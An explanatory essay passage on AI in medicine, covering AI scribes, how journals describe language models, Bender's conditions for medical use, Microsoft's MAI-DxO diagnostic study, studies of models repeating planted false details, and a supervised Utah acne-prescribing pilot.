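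The Royal College of Physicians objected that these products also "identify, interpret and prioritise" information. This is particularly relevant to omissions, because selecting what is important also means selecting what to leave out. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a further criticism, that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

NHS England's guidance on patient information also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the note. This protects privacy, but an auditor can then no longer find omissions by comparing the note with what the patient said, though they can still check whether it makes sense. Organisations may keep the recording and transcript for longer to monitor a scribe's accuracy.

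## Diagnosis and medical advice, and what clinicians and patients are led to expect

A doctor who checks an AI-written note can compare it with what the patient said. Diagnostic advice is harder to check, because often nobody knows the right answer until a test comes back or the patient gets worse. Doctors therefore depend more on what they have read about these systems, and the descriptions differ widely. In October 2026 Microsoft announced its diagnosis research under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), while medical journals have often introduced language models as word predictors that sometimes make things up.

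### Descriptions in medical journals

*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models to grade other models' medical output. Its introduction comes close to the parrot description when it says that a model estimates the likelihood of word sequences, which lets it answer fluently "without explicit understanding or intent". It then reports that models have performed at or near expert level in clinical reasoning and diagnosis, but can also invent laboratory values and express unwarranted certainty. The parrot description helps explain these failures, but few readers would predict the near-expert results from it.

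Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, concentrate on hallucinations, which they define as false or fabricated information given without warning. In explaining the cause, they write that a model generates each token by considering the previous one and not the whole sequence, but current models use all the tokens in the context. A model that used only the last token would continue "The capital of Australia is" and "The patient's blood group is" in the same way, since both end in "is". A doctor who believed this explanation would see no point in following the guide's sound advice to describe a patient in detail.

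The rest of its practical advice is also sound. It tells doctors to try a model on standard scenarios before using it, to regenerate answers several times to see how much they vary, and to report errors and near misses so that a hospital learns which subjects are prone to errors. It also warns that a model may not ask for important information the user has left out.

Another introduction for clinicians, *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, says hallucinations are a consequence of calibrated models, citing the proof by Kalai and Vempala. But it explains calibration as agreement between confidence and accuracy, which isn't the sense used in the proof. A reader could wrongly conclude that a model with reliable confidence scores must hallucinate more.

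Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched four databases for work published up to July 2026. They found 2,051 records and included 21 sources, only five of them empirical. One of those five tested a system that supports students' independent study and is not specifically medical. The other 16 sources were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces, including Roustan and Bastardot's guide.

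The small number suggests that a doctor who looks up "hallucination" will find more opinion than measurement. It doesn't mean that researchers have hardly tested medical AI, because Heydari and Alavi accepted only sources that dealt directly with hallucinations or the reliability of AI output in medicine.

### Bender's conditions for medical use

In a November 2023 lecture at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, Bender explained when she considers synthetic text acceptable. Her slides, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), limit it to cases where the wording matters and the content doesn't, or where somebody can check the content thoroughly and efficiently. The text's fluency must not mislead anyone, and users must be able to filter out bias and protect private data. The task must not need originality, and the developer must have used fair labour and no stolen data.

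For safe use, she also asks for documented training data, tests on the intended task, a version that doesn't change without users knowing, and clear labelling. A person or organisation must be accountable for the content.

She then applied some of these conditions to particular uses. She thought doctors could check an automatic transcript or a draft discharge summary, but wasn't sure they would have time. She thought they could also check a description of test results, but would not have time. A diagnostic assistant failed her conditions for both doctors and patients, as did a system that answers patients' medical questions. She was more favourable to a chatbot that helps patients search a database of vetted information. She concluded that checking takes so much time and expertise that the output is "almost never useful" in high-stakes settings such as most of medicine.

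The conditions help a hospital more than the parrot comparison in the same slides does. They concern the task and the people doing it, so a hospital can apply most of them without deciding whether a model means anything by its words.

Her verdict on diagnosis seems too sweeping, however. A doctor can sometimes test a suggested diagnosis without understanding how the system reached it. If a chatbot suggests scurvy, a blood test for vitamin C will help confirm or rule it out. The suggestion that nothing serious is wrong is much harder to test. The conditions also leave out what would happen without the system. The doctor might miss an illness that the system would have found.

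### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's researchers measured this in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each exercise opens with a few sentences about a patient, and the doctor or AI system can then ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis.

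A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the journal didn't report a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up one that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was a false trail. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

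Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a procedure in which an existing language model plays five doctors in turn. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper, in which a patient had months of falls, leg weakness, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, looked for a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

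MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

Recalling published answers is unlikely to explain these results. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the others.

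The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, however. All 21 in the 2025 version were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either. The system's lead was also smaller on the typical cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

A language model graded the answers, which worries Genovese and colleagues because a model that can produce a flawed recommendation may also approve one. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 both made the system's diagnoses and graded them. Doctors also graded 56 of the system's answers and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those, so favouritism in the grading probably does not explain the system's lead.

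A greater limitation is that every patient in the hard cases was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a vague complaint, 20 have a serious illness. A system that flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the others would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only 14% of its alarms would be correct, and each false one could lead to an unnecessary scan or biopsy.

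Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. It matched and often outperformed doctors, as Michigan Public reports in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). M3 Global Research puts the number of patients at 76, so the difference is about nine people. The model also benefited from records in which hospital staff had already written down what seemed important.

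### False details and faulty reasoning

A record can also be wrong, and a language model may repeat the error. In a study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) planted one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, in each of 300 written cases. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model. Telling the models to use only clinically validated information reduced the average from 66% to 44%. These models are now old, so the rates matter less than the kind of error.

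The falsehood here came from the person who wrote the case, whereas "hallucination" suggests that the model made it up. A doctor who expected the model to invent things might check the answer for strange additions and overlook the mistake in the question. "Parrot" is a better guide to this error, at least where the model accepts what it is given.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as unlike real use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. The misrepresentation was intentional, but medical records also contain accidental errors. If an AI scribe notes that a patient received a splint when the doctor had decided against it, a diagnostic system may later rely on that error.

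Access to documents can help a model reject a false detail. One of the five empirical studies in Heydari and Alavi's review tested a urology system that looked up documents before answering. When asked about "Aadhises", a disease the researchers had invented, the system identified it as fabricated and declined to give an unsupported answer. The study had only 150 questions, and the quality of the documents limits the quality of such a system's answers.

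Documents help less if a model has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. According to Heydari and Alavi, Yubin Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). Having the models write out intermediate steps reduced the errors. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 97.9%, against 61.9% for its medical model MedGemma, so a doctor shouldn't assume that a specialised model is safer.

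The 64% figure is less certain than it looks. The people who classified the errors agreed only moderately, and the close analysis covered 20 cases. It can also be hard to tell whether a wrong conclusion came from a bad inference or a missing fact. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that confabulation is just filling gaps in memory. A model can also go wrong with common drugs and familiar facts, so doctors have reason to be careful with these as well as with rare diseases.

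In a pharmacy study included in the same review, for example, six of eight AI systems overlooked reasons not to give a patient a particular drug. Only one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noticed that a man had been diagnosed with an ovarian cyst, an error that takes no obscure knowledge to spot. The study used only four scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

Settling too early on one explanation is another failure of reasoning. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* in which models tended to do this when several diagnoses were possible. GPT-5 made a similar mistake with the scurvy patient. To guard against this, Microsoft's procedure includes a doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis.

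### When people act on the advice

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised multiple-choice tests because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", The Express Tribune reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's exercise improves on these tests by making the system ask for information. But the Gatekeeper answers the system's questions accurately and in clinical language, which many patients can't do.

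Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used any other source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

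The models' medical knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle. People left out details that mattered, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients failed to predict these problems, which is a reason for caution about Microsoft's results. The participants in Bean's study weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are also old, and a newer one that asked better questions could do much better with the same people.

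In one of Nori and colleagues' cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 pursued an antibiotic as the possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. With a real patient, that question would have helped only if the patient admitted drinking it.

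Doctors can describe a case properly and are better able to judge an answer, but wrong advice affects them too. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others.

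The trial shows that training and general caution didn't fully protect the doctors. It doesn't show that they would have been better off without AI, because both groups had it. That depends on how often the advice is right:

advice helps overall if a × g > (1 − a) × l

Here a is the share of advice that is correct, g is the average gain in accuracy when it is correct, and l is the average loss when it is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The advice helps overall only if it is correct more than 75% of the time. At 95% it raises accuracy by 8 points, and at 60% it lowers accuracy by 6. A doctor might therefore be more accurate when using a chatbot for one task and less accurate when using the same chatbot for another.

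Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date. The study should show how much of its accuracy the system keeps with real patients, but not whether its advice improves their health.

### What a clinician needs to know

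Neither phrase indicates a model's error rate on a particular task. A doctor who had heard only that language models are stochastic parrots would hardly expect one to outperform generalists on difficult cases. Someone who had heard that they sometimes hallucinate might expect a good model to be reliable except when it occasionally makes something up, and would not be ready for it to accept a false detail in the patient's record.

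Even a well-measured error rate doesn't show whether a system indicates which of its answers are likely to be wrong. MAI-DxO got 83% of the hard cases right. If it was clearly less confident about the other 17%, a doctor could send those patients to a specialist and accept more of the remaining answers. If it was equally confident about all the cases, the doctor would have to check every answer.

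Omissions can also be harder to detect than false claims. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five language models checked answers to patients' questions. The models' ratings matched those of clinicians 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether something was missing. The first figure may be higher partly because few of the answers contradicted the consensus. A hospital that used such a checker would still have good reason to look for omissions itself.

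The 2021 parrot paper and Bender's conditions for medical use give direct guidance only on who is responsible for the text. Neither "stochastic parrot" nor "hallucination" mentions responsibility, and a doctor who hears "stochastic parrot" without the argument behind it could easily miss that issue.

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 addresses several of these needs for one narrow task. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the state allowed Nolla Health's AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it is used. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

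If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no errors among 100 patients would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record at that stage would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. These limits assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the reviewers catch every mistake. Qazi and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt the second assumption, and a reviewer may not learn about a symptom or a pregnancy that the patient never mentioned.

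A good record with acne creams would also be little evidence of safety with blood thinners, where a mistake could be fatal. Before the system could prescribe those, doctors would have to start again with a new set of patients and a much lower tolerance for error.
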